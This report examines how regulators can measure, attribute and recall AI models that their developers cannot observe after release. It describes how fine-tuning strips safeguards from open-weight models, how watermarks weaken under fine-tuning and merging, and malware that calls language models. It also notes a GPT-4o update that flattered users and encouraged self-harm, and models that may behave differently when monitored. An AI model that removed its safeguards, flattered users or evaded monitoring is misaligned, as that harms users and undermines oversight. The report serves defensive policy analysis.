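# Regulating AI Systems That Cannot Be Observed After Release: Options Between Full Deployment and a Ban

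## Why some AI systems cannot be observed after release

An AI system is unobservable after release when the people answerable for it cannot see what it does. A familiar example is a model that anyone can download and run on their own computer. Some models that are not available for public download are equally unobservable, because customers run them inside networks that the developer cannot access. Much AI regulation assumes that the developer can monitor a model in use, report problems and switch it off, but that assumption fails in both cases. Regulators have many options between letting anyone publish any model and forbidding publication, the two answers that public argument tends to offer. How well each option works depends on what someone can still see and do after the model is released.

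### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Loading it takes at least 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. They can also fine-tune it by training it a little further on their own examples, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour.

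With a hosted model, the weights file stays on servers that the developer or a contractor controls. Users send requests and receive answers over a network, through a chat page or a programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has released for download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) considers the label "open source", often used for such models, an overstatement, since many developers who publish weights keep back the training data or the full code. The weights matter most to a regulator because they are enough to run the model and to change it.

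People who have a model's file may still lack the hardware to run it. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the graphics chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B cost $200,000 or more, while a small version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model ran on a personal computer. People without the hardware can rent it or buy access from a firm that hosts the open model. DeepSeek sold access to its v3 model while also giving the weights away. The same model can therefore be observable on one server but not on another, so it makes more sense to classify deployments than models.

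### Who can see what

A hosted model whose provider keeps logs is the easiest kind to observe. The provider can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse, limit how fast an account sends requests, and block it. It can also withdraw an update. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI reversed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. But logs record only what a user asked for and what the model returned, not what the user then did with it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede that providers of closed models have only a narrow view of actual downstream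 use. A regulator sees only the logs that the provider hands over or that the law can compel it to disclose.

Some providers agree to keep no record of prompts or answers, typically for customers with confidential data. An automatic filter can still stop a request as it arrives, and the provider can still close an account or withdraw the model. But if someone discovers a harm in June, the provider cannot look up the answers a particular user received in March.

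In a third arrangement, a closed model runs inside the customer's own network, where the customer controls the machines and the records. The Claude case below is an example.

Models also run on phones and laptops. A manufacturer can build one into a product so that it works offline, and no trace of its use has to leave the device. Solaiman and colleagues list difficulty of monitoring among the risks of powerful on-device models. A manufacturer that keeps an update channel can replace or disable the model on devices that go online, but an owner who manages to extract the model file is in much the same position as someone who downloaded it.

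Downloaded weights are the extreme case. A developer can publish safety filters alongside the model, but a user who runs the model can leave them out, and fine-tuning can remove the safeguards trained into the weights. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish the result, after which people with no skill can run it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million monthly downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI could not have reversed that release as it reversed the GPT-4o update. Taking a file down from a site makes it harder to find but does not affect the copies people already have. The developer also knows little about how those copies are used, because the download figure counts only file transfers, and most of the information available to anyone not running the model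 is similarly indirect.

### Claude in a classified network

Litigation between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, now also known as the Department of War, showed that a closed model can be just as hard for its developer to observe. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. It wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and in early 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the supporting memorandum, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

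The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it supplies the model. After that, the company cannot read the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model does not update itself, and the department and its cloud providers test each newly trained version before approving it. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot intervene. By contrast, safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes stop it. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two bans or checking compliance with them. In April, Axios's *Anthropic* (2026) had reported the company's own summary that it had no visibility, no technical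 ability to control the model and no "kill switch".

The government backed away from the claim of backdoor access, and in August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic on most counts. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department on a separate designation under a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's reason, that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". That concern seems to be about what a developer builds into a model, rather than access to a model already delivered. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed it as ongoing in November.

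The practical effect of this arrangement became clear after a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, killing at least 120 children. US Central Command was choosing targets with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that uses Claude and other tools to generate and rank targets. In a Bloomberg interview that June, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He added that he thought Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision had held. The Next Web objected that he could not know this without knowing how the models were used, which seems right unless he was taking the department's word for it. Systems described as unobservable are nearly always unobservable only to particular parties. In this case,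 if anyone can reconstruct Claude's part in the strike, it is the military and its contractors, who hold whatever records exist.

### Measurement, attribution and recall

Four parties recur in what follows. The developer trained the model, the operator runs it in a product or task, the host supplies storage or computing, and the user gives it instructions. In the Pentagon's case Anthropic is the developer, Palantir and the military are operators, cloud companies are hosts, and an analyst at a keyboard is the user. A regulator dealing with any of them wants to be able to do three things:

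- Measurement is finding out what a released system does and how often, whoever is responsible.
- Attribution is tracing an observed act or harm to a particular model, operator or user.
- Recall is stopping a released system from being used, wholly or in part.

Measurement, attribution and recall are separate abilities, and having one does not guarantee the others. Investigators have established that modified open-weight image models are the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, a finding that Casper and colleagues cite. This measurement does not identify who made a given image or provide a way to withdraw the models. Attribution can also succeed when recall is impossible. Critics alleged that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's Llama models despite a licence that forbade it, and Özcan and colleagues observe that the licence offered little practical protection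 once the weights were public. Recall, in turn, does not require measurement. On March 5, 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, an order they could carry out without anyone outside the Pentagon learning how Claude had been used there.

Official statistics on AI incidents are less reliable when an AI system's role in them is unknown. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the Minab strike under the title *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), although according to the entry, it is uncertain how the military used the model. A count of AI incidents will therefore include a case in which Claude may have contributed a great deal or nothing.

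The table shows how the three abilities apply to each kind of deployment, assuming nobody has stolen or leaked the weights of the closed models.

| Type of release | Measurement | Attribution | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with logs | Yes, by the provider, up to the point where the answer leaves its servers | Usually to an account, sometimes to a person | Yes, quickly |
| Hosted, no records kept | Live only | Weak after the event | Yes, quickly |
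| Closed model in a customer's private or classified network | By the customer | By the customer | By the customer |
| Built into a personal device | Little, unless the device reports back | Mostly from evidence on the device | Partial, through updates |
| Downloaded weights | Indirect signals and samples | Only from evidence outside the developer's control | Not for copies already made |

Capabilities can also move between rows over time. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. A capability in the first row this year may well be in the last row next year, regardless of what the company that first built it decides.

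### Between unrestricted release and a ban

There is a serious case for publishing weights. Some research on how models work inside requires the weights, and outsiders who have them can check a developer's claims. A hospital or a company can run the model on its own premises, so that sensitive data never leaves. Smaller firms can build on a strong model without paying for its training, which weakens the hold of a few large companies, and speakers of languages that those companies neglect can adapt it for themselves. Defenders against cyberattacks can run and modify a model on their own systems. Tse and colleagues describe all of these benefits. They have an interest, since one of the two organisations behind their framework publishes open-weight models, but they also hold that openness carries "distinct, irreversible risks".

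The strongest argument against publishing a model's weights is that no one can undo it, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later. A provider can limit the harm from a mistake about a hosted model once it notices, but published weights and every modified copy remain available for people to misuse unobserved. How much this should count depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If criminals can easily get the same help elsewhere, publication adds little risk.

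That consideration also weighs against a ban, at least one that a single country or company imposes alone. In 2025 Anthropic treated its closed model Opus 4 as potentially dangerous with respect to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek's downloadable R1 scored higher on general benchmarks at the time, though those benchmarks do not correspond to Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests. The evidence on both sides is also limited. Özcan and colleagues had to infer the economic value of open models largely from studies of open-source software and open science. They had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse by July 2025, but they warn against reading this as proof of safety.

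Several tools occupy the space between. From roughly the lightest to the heaviest, they are:

- Liability, usually with insurance behind it, makes someone pay after a harm, provided the victim can trace the harm to them.
- Monitoring and reporting duties require developers or operators to look for harms and tell a regulator about them.
- Duties on intermediaries fall on the model-sharing sites, cloud hosts and chip suppliers that may still have a hand on the model after its developer has let go.
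- Pre-release testing moves the examination to the last moment at which the developer can still decide not to publish.
- Staged release widens access in steps, with a decision before each one, and may stop for good at vetted researchers or at a closed test environment that never exposes the weights.
- Conditional approval is permission to release that depends on continuing conditions and that the regulator can withdraw, which is practicable for hosted models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on which the US government had imposed restrictions by mid-June 2026, as reported in Iran Herald's *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models*.

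Tse and colleagues turn part of this range into a decision rule that sorts models into three zones: green for full release of the weights, yellow for staged or restricted access, and red for models whose release the developer suspends. They offer no equivalent of suspension for a model found to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, so everyone else who hosts, runs or defends against the model has to respond.

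## What can still be measured after release

Responding to a problem with a released model requires some idea of how people are using it. Nobody keeps a central record of how downloaded weights are used, so the only evidence is indirect, such as download counts, modified copies posted in public, servers visible from the internet, logs at companies that run models, and reports of abuse or harm. Each of these signals covers part of total use, and for most of them nobody knows how large that part is.

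### Download counts

Hugging Face is the main source of open weights and of statistics about them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) lists what the site records for each model, which includes its name, downloads, likes, task, software library, upload date and tags, but nothing about how people use it.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the paper's nine authors work at Hugging Face. Because automated software often fetches the same file repeatedly, the researchers counted at most one download of a model per user per day. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models and 97.6% of all downloads. Old models still looked implausibly popular. For example, vLLM, a widely used program for running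 models, automatically downloads a small, outdated model whenever its developers test their code. The researchers therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. This seems reasonable for tracking popularity, but it would hide anyone who keeps using an older model for a harmful purpose.

Total downloads are also a poor guide to how much people use powerful models. The mean model downloaded in 2025 had about 20 billion weights, but the median had 406 million. Among the most popular models, which the team examined by hand, text generators accounted for about a fifth of that year's downloads. Much of the rest went to models that classify text, process images or do other narrow tasks.

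*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads of about 1,500 prominent language models by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. Lambert and Brand count every request for a file and filter out unusual spikes only in the older data, so their total is not comparable with that of Longpre and colleagues. They note that automated tests and bots inflate the counts, particularly for small models, but that a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download. The counts also omit cloud services that keep their own copies and rival sites such as China's ModelScope.

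According to the journal submission of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the data also exclude models that were removed or made private before the researchers collected the data. The missing models would include those that Hugging Face took down for breaking its rules, so this gap matters more to a regulator than to an economist.

### Modified versions on public hubs

A developer cannot tell that someone has stripped a model's safeguards unless the modified model appears in public, but researchers can count the ones that do. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 55 search terms and checking everything published by 15 prolific accounts. The firm used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates and identified 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, plus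 another 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts had published 52% of the copies.

A search of this kind finds models whose publishers advertise what they have done. It misses models with neutral names and models that nobody posted, and it counts the same weights more than once if they appear in several places. Casper and colleagues describe methods for inferring a model's ancestry from its weights, which would make researchers less dependent on labels.

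Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to get around the labelling problem. Testing every model was impractical, because Hugging Face held 700,000 language models in June 2024, and at ten minutes each, installing them on one machine would take about 13 years. The team mapped how 17,104 models derived from one another and from particular training datasets. Starting from 1,218 models known to be uncensored, they used an algorithm to infer which others were likely to be, and arrived at 11,598. They tested a random 84 of these, and all were uncensored. The test is good evidence that the method raises few false alarms, but it does not show how many uncensored models the method missed.

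The two totals count different things, so they do not show a trend or contradict each other. Lin and colleagues include base models that never had safeguards, one of them with more than 19 million downloads, whereas 10a Labs looked for models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. Lin and colleagues also found that a third of their models had spread to five other platforms, whose downloads Hugging Face does not count.

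Both studies measure supply, which is a weak proxy for use. 10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classified a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Most of that rise came before the largest jump in the supply of modified models and coincided with improvements in the software people use to install them. A regulator who watched only the number of modified models would have missed the rise in applications. The applications are also a selective sample, since criminals have little reason to publish their code.

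### Scans for exposed servers

Some private use is visible from outside because the people running a model have left their server open to the internet. Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on by default, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for such servers with the internet-scanning company Censys and reported on the search in *Silent Brothers*, published in early 2026.

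Over 293 days, researchers made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 separate hosts in 130 countries. More than a third of the hosts appeared exactly once, while about 23,000 appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for roughly three-quarters of all observations. Most of the exposed hosts were therefore fleeting, but this smaller group was fairly stable, and its size is probably a better guide to regular use than the total.

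The scan also recorded what each host was set up to do. Almost half advertised that their model could operate other software, for example by running code. At least 201 had standing instructions that removed safety limits, and there may be more because the researchers could read only the instructions that a server revealed. They did not see what users asked or what the models answered. An exposed server can also sit idle, and hosts on home and telecom networks tended to store more models but run them less of the time.

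Nobody knows what share of private use an Ollama scan covers. It misses everyone who kept the default setting and everyone who runs a model with different software. The sample therefore overrepresents careless users relative to well-run companies and competent criminals. The count is still a reliable minimum, and another team could repeat the scan.

The signals also differ on which models people use most. Alibaba's Qwen family led in downloads, with 942 million by March 2026 against 476 million for Meta's Llama. Llama was first on the exposed servers by every measure that SentinelLABS tried. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models and so records actual use, DeepSeek led in January 2026 and no Llama model was among the ten most used open models. Lambert and Brand argue that the available usage data all follow the same trends as downloads, which looks right for the broad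 shift from American to Chinese models but not for individual families. Some of the difference comes from timing, and Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter's customers unrepresentative, but a regulator deciding which model to worry about would still get a different answer from each source.

### Logs held by operators and hosts

A company that runs an open-weight model for others, such as the operator of an app built on Llama, can keep the same records as the provider of a closed model, including prompts and answers. A cloud company that rents out a bare machine usually knows less, perhaps only who is paying, for what hardware and for how long. In the Ollama scan, the largest cloud companies accounted for 32% of exposed hosts, and home and telecom networks for another 32%. If private use in general were similarly spread, which is a big assumption, about a third of it would be on machines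 whose owner bills the person responsible.

Little of this information is shared. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 study by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found that developers often lack access to deployment data, while the app makers who have it may be unable to share it because of privacy rules or unwilling to because of competition. The study found little evidence that anyone tracks how open models are used and shares the data. Providers of closed models monitor for abuse but rarely publish summaries of what they find.

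Even complete logs leave a lot unanswered, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found when it asked the people who do this work. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops held in spring 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The result is a catalogue of difficulties that practitioners reported, and it does not measure how often each one occurs. Several of them apply to a provider with full access:

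- There is often no correct answer to compare an output with, or it arrives late and at great expense. A log may contain a thousand medical answers without anyone knowing which were wrong.
- The same prompt can produce different outputs, so one good answer in the log is weak evidence about the next.
- Records of a single task may be scattered over the systems of several companies, and employees may use personal accounts that their employer never sees.
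- People cannot review live use at the speed and scale at which it happens, and automated reviewers need checking themselves.
- A model might behave differently when it can tell that someone is monitoring it.

Participants also asked how to monitor a model in a secure network with no outside connection, but the report records no answer. It has one short passage on open-weight models, in which a participant calls them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

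### Abuse on comparable hosted models

If nobody can observe a downloaded model, the best substitute may be a provider's count of attempted abuse on a hosted model with similar abilities. The closest comparison is a hosted copy of the same weights, such as the one on DeepSeek's own service.

Data from a hosted service probably understate the share of private use that is serious misuse. People with something to hide have a reason to avoid a service that keeps logs, and those whose accounts the provider closes can move to a private copy. The provider's filters also block some requests that a modified private model would answer, so some harms that were only attempted on the hosted service would have been completed on a private copy. Hosted data could overstate minor abuse, however, because typing a rude request into a website takes less effort than installing a model.

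Providers have to study this use without reading their customers' conversations. Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, uses a language model to summarise conversations and sort them into groups, so analysts see the groups rather than individual chats. They can learn what share of users want help with code, for example, but not who those users are. The researchers who built Clio, whom Rao and colleagues cite, describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, because narrower groups are more informative but make it easier to identify someone. Such summaries can easily miss a dangerous use that only a handful of people attempt. Clio also cannot establish what a user intended, and its builders warn that patterns on one company's service may not hold on another's.

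Clio can summarise conversations because they all pass through Anthropic's servers. With downloaded weights, the conversations stay on the user's machine, so analysts can't see them, however well the method protects privacy. The makers of local software could build in anonymous reporting, and some users would leave it on, but they would be the ones with the least to hide. Anyone else could switch it off or use a different program. Companies that host open weights for the public could use Clio's method, so part of an open model's use can be measured if they cooperate.

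### Threat reports and incident databases

Threat-intelligence reports describe particular attackers and how they work. AI providers publish some based on their own logs, and security companies publish others based on attacks against their customers or posts in criminal forums. According to SentinelLABS, leading providers have reported criminal groups and state-backed actors using their platforms for spam, phishing, disinformation and network intrusion. The evidence is thinner for open models. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings related to uncensored models, some with instructions for beginners.

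These reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists. They cover only what investigators pursued and were willing to publish, so they over-represent large campaigns, clumsy attackers and topics that help sell security products. Victims contribute limited evidence because many organisations lack the expertise to recognise an attack that used AI.

Incident databases cover a broader range of harms in less detail. The best known are the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database and a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each has its own criteria for what counts as an incident, according to a paper cited by Rao and colleagues, and one workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The databases are likely to include a dramatic failure by a famous chatbot, but probably not a fraud that used a modified open model, since neither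 the victim nor the reporter knows that a model was involved. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not look like an incident to any one of them. The databases therefore undercount harm from open models in particular, by an unknown amount.

### The missing denominator

Suppose a regulator learns of ten harmful incidents involving a downloadable model in one year. To turn that into a rate, it needs to know how much people used the model and what share of harms anyone reported:

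reported incidents = total tasks × harms per task × share of harms reported

For downloaded weights, only the figure on the left is available. The numbers below are invented, but both columns fit the same ten reports.

| | Heavy use, good reporting | Light use, poor reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the year | 50 million | 2 million |
| Share of harms reported | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 10 |
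| Actual harms | 20 | 1,000 |
| Harms per million tasks | 0.4 | 500 |

The rates differ by a factor of 1,250, which is the product of a factor of 25 from uncertainty about use and a factor of 50 from uncertainty about reporting. Counting downloads instead of tasks does not help much, because one download may represent no tasks or millions.

An absence of reports is reassuring only if there are already grounds to believe that most harms get reported. If a model caused 100 harms in a year and each had a 1% chance of being reported, independently of the others, there would be a 37% chance of no reports at all. If each had a 50% chance, a year without reports would be practically impossible.

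Trends in reported incidents are equally hard to interpret. Reports could double because the model became more dangerous, because more people used it, or because journalists took an interest. Cumulative downloads of leading open models grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, so if reported incidents only doubled over that period, each use might have become safer.

A survey could ask a random sample of businesses or households which models they run and how often. This would give a rough denominator for incident rates, though only for people willing to answer. Statisticians can also use the overlap between two incident databases to estimate how many incidents both missed. If one database held 10 incidents and another 12, with 6 in common, the estimated total would be 20, including 4 that neither recorded. But the method assumes that the databases are independent. Two that both rely on the news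 will tend to overlap more than independent ones would, which makes the estimate too low.

### What a regulator could rest a decision on

None of these signals can show that a downloaded model is harmless in use, but they can support other decisions. The signals appear below in order from the strongest basis for action to the weakest.

1. **Logs from companies that serve the same weights.** These can give a rate for that service and justify ordering it to block a particular use. The rate does not extend to private copies.
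2. **Abuse data from comparable hosted models.** If a hosted model attracts serious misuse, that is a good reason to be cautious about publishing the weights of a similar one.
3. **Threat-intelligence reports whose evidence the regulator can examine.** One well-documented case is enough to warn likely targets, though even a large number would not establish how common the misuse is.
4. **Internet scans.** They provide a minimum number of exposed servers and a list of networks whose owners someone could notify.
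5. **Counts of modified versions.** These are enough to reject a developer's claim that nobody will remove a model's safeguards. They can also direct a model-sharing site to the few accounts that publish most of the copies. Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of all downloads on its platform to models from individuals or from groups with no clear home country, so it may be hard to go further and pursue the publishers.
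6. **Download counts.** They can help a regulator choose which models to examine first.
7. **Totals from incident databases.** A single entry may be worth investigating, but a rise or fall in the total is not a sound reason to tighten or relax a rule.

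## Tracing harm to a model, an operator or a user

To trace a harmful output, such as malware or a fake photograph, investigators need to establish which model produced it, who ran the model, and who gave it the instruction. For a hosted model, they can often establish all three from one company's logs. For a model run from downloaded weights, they need separate evidence for each, as two pieces of malware discovered in 2025 illustrate.

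Researchers at the security company ESET found the first, a ransomware program they named PromptLock, on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. The program contained written instructions for an open-weight OpenAI model, which wrote new attack code on each run. ESET could therefore identify the model from the file, but all it knew about the program's origin was that someone in the United States had uploaded it. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, the origin became known when researchers at New York University said they had built the program as an academic prototype.

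Investigators knew which model LAMEHUG, malware emailed to Ukrainian officials in July 2025, used and who hosted it. The program sent requests to a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on Hugging Face's servers and executed the commands that came back. An analysis in the AI Incident Database counted about 270 Hugging Face access tokens, which identify accounts to the service. Even so, Ukraine's computer emergency team linked the campaign to APT28, a Russian government hacking group, with only a "moderate level of confidence", according to the alert quoted in Security Affairs' *LameHug*. The team did not give its reasons, as Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) points out, and the emails came from compromised accounts. MITRE ATT&CK, a reference catalogue of attackers' methods, omits the qualification and states that APT28 has used LAMEHUG.

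The operator can also be known while the model's role is not, as in the Minab strike, where Claude's part in choosing the target was unknown.

### Watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical bias in a model's choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates according to their probabilities. In a common scheme, the software uses a secret key to select a fraction of the vocabulary at each step, called the green list, and makes those tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the bias, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If the list covers a quarter of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, give or take six. The chance of finding 80 or more by accident is a few in a million. Image watermarks similarly hide a signal in small changes to the pixels.

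The provider of a hosted model can add this bias while generating each answer. People who run downloaded weights control that step themselves, so researchers have tried to build the bias into the weights, either by training a model to imitate watermarked text or by editing its weights directly. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) edits only the final layer. Its detector, when set to flag 1% of unmarked passages, caught at least 99% of marked passages from two models of about 7 billion weights each. Compressing the models had almost no effect on detection. After ordinary fine-tuning to follow instructions, detection on instruction-following answers fell to 70% for OpenStamp and to between 9% and 71% for three rival methods. All four held up much better on news text.

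In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found steeper losses with a different model and different fine-tuning. Detection of a standard watermark fell from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and to 28–40% on other subjects. Merging, which combines the weights of several models to pool their skills, cut detection of another watermark from 89% to 34%. People fine-tune and merge models for ordinary reasons, and Hugging Face holds more than 40,000 merged models. The team also trained a watermark to survive merging, which raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points under one common merging method.

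A watermark can therefore be good evidence when it is present, but its absence is very weak evidence of where a text came from. Even a positive result has weaknesses as evidence in court. OpenStamp's detector has no formal error rate, because its scores on unmarked text vary with the text's source. Scharff and colleagues also point to earlier work on spoofing, in which an attacker produces text that a detector wrongly attributes to a watermarked model. Everyone who downloads a model also gets the same file and therefore the same watermark, so it can identify the model but not the operator or the user.

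Developers also have to insert the mark before release. OpenStamp works only if the developer keeps the unmarked weights private, so it cannot be used on models already published. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025 and found no mention of watermarks or any other method of tracing a model. The developers may have used such methods without reporting them, but a regulator could not assume that they did.

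### Fingerprints and lineage tests

A fingerprint identifies a model rather than a text. Investigators need this when the evidence is a model file on a seized laptop, or a chatbot that sells fraud scripts and runs on an unnamed model. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of fingerprinting and text watermarking, text watermarks are not enough to establish a model's identity.

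A developer can implant a fingerprint by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, and later put that question to the suspect model. Other fingerprints are intrinsic, meaning that they use patterns the model already has. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) also distinguishes methods that need the suspect model's weights from those that need only its answers. This distinction matters more to an investigator, because someone with access to a website but not to the server behind it can use only the second kind.

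Recent results for model fingerprints are better than those for text watermarks, though uneven. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), implanted fingerprints survived compression and, in most of the models tested, later fine-tuning. *CTCC* (2025) compared several implanted fingerprints and found that many of the earlier designs weakened badly or failed after common modifications. The intrinsic method in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) gave similarity scores close to 1, the maximum, for every fine-tuned version of a Llama 2 model, while two older methods did less well on some of them. *SELF* (2025) reports that its fingerprint resisted attempts to disguise a model's ancestry or fake a link to an unrelated model. In most of these tests, the inventors of a method chose the modifications it had to withstand, so a determined opponent might still defeat it.

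Nobody can add an implanted fingerprint or a watermark to a model that is already public. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) avoid this limitation in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* by searching for prompts on which a published model has distinctive preferences between tokens, then checking whether a suspect model shares those preferences.

A lineage test checks whether one model was made by modifying another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) does this by comparing the models' weights. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models that started separately should match no better than chance. Under certain assumptions about how the models were built and trained, the test gives the exact probability that two unrelated models would match at least as closely as the pair being tested. It still works after long fine-tuning. A more flexible version doesn't give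 exact probabilities, but it can identify which parts of a model came from another, such as the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that were used in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, needed only answers. Their test works as follows:

1. Send the suspect model and the possible parent the same random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation.
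2. Record the share of prompts on which both produce the same first token.
3. Do the same for the suspect and a set of control models that are unrelated to it.
4. Declare a match only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control.

Among more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90% to 95% of the parent-child pairs the test reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true pairs. The largest model had 4 billion weights, about a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test, and they warn that models trained on similar data may look related when they are not.

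A dispute in South Korea in January 2026 showed that the control models are essential. The chief executive of Sionic AI accused a competitor, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. Upstage was taking part in a government programme that required entrants to train models from scratch. The evidence was a 96.8% similarity between certain weights in the two models. Upstage disclosed its training records in a live broadcast the next day, and the accuser apologised the day after that, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

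Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* traces the mistake to the weights being compared, which tend to be positive and close together in any language model, so almost any two models score highly. Microsoft's independently developed Phi model scored about 0.99 against both Solar and GLM. After Sionic AI subtracted each model's average, the correlation between Solar and GLM was about 0.01, compared with about 1.0 for a model that is derived from GLM. Upstage could clear its name within days because it had kept its training records and was willing to publish them. A hobbyist facing the same accusation might not have such records or an audience for a rebuttal.

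### One match among a thousand

Even a well-designed test becomes unreliable when an investigator uses it to check many candidate models. Suppose a fraud service runs on an unknown model, and the investigator tests it against 1,000 candidates, one of which is the true source. If the test never misses the right model but wrongly matches an unrelated one 1% of the time, it will produce, on average, about ten false matches along with the true one.

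false matches = 999 × 0.01 ≈ 10

chance that any one match is correct = 1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

If only one pair in a thousand is related and the test has a 1% false-positive rate, a match is right about one time in eleven. Someone told only the false-positive rate would probably think a match was 99% certain. If the test also missed 15% of true sources, the middle of the range that Nikolić and colleagues found, a match would be right about one time in thirteen. They report that 90% to 95% of matches were correct, but that figure depends on the proportion of related pairs in their test set and would be much lower in a search where related pairs are this rare.

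If other evidence has narrowed the field to three models, a match from the same test, with its 1% error rate, is right about 98% of the time. A stricter threshold, with one false match in 100,000 comparisons, would make a match 99% reliable even across all thousand models, but it would miss more true sources. Requiring a match on a second test with a 1% error rate would give about 91% reliability across the thousand, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. If both tests mistook similar training data for common descent, they would tend to wrongly identify the same model.

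Searches in practice could be much larger. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping the ancestry of everything on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, which at a 1% error rate would yield tens of thousands of false matches. Watermark detectors also produce false matches. If one post in a thousand on a social network came from a watermarked model, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would make about ten false matches for every correct one.

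### Account records and agent identifiers

None of these techniques can identify a person. Doing so usually requires records from the computing provider, such as payment details, network addresses, login times and access tokens. How much these records reveal depends on whether the provider checked the customer's identity. In the LAMEHUG case, 270 tokens could have led investigators to the accounts that held them, but an account that was stolen or opened under a false name leads to the wrong person. If the model ran on a private computer, investigators need to identify a suspect before they can seize the machine.

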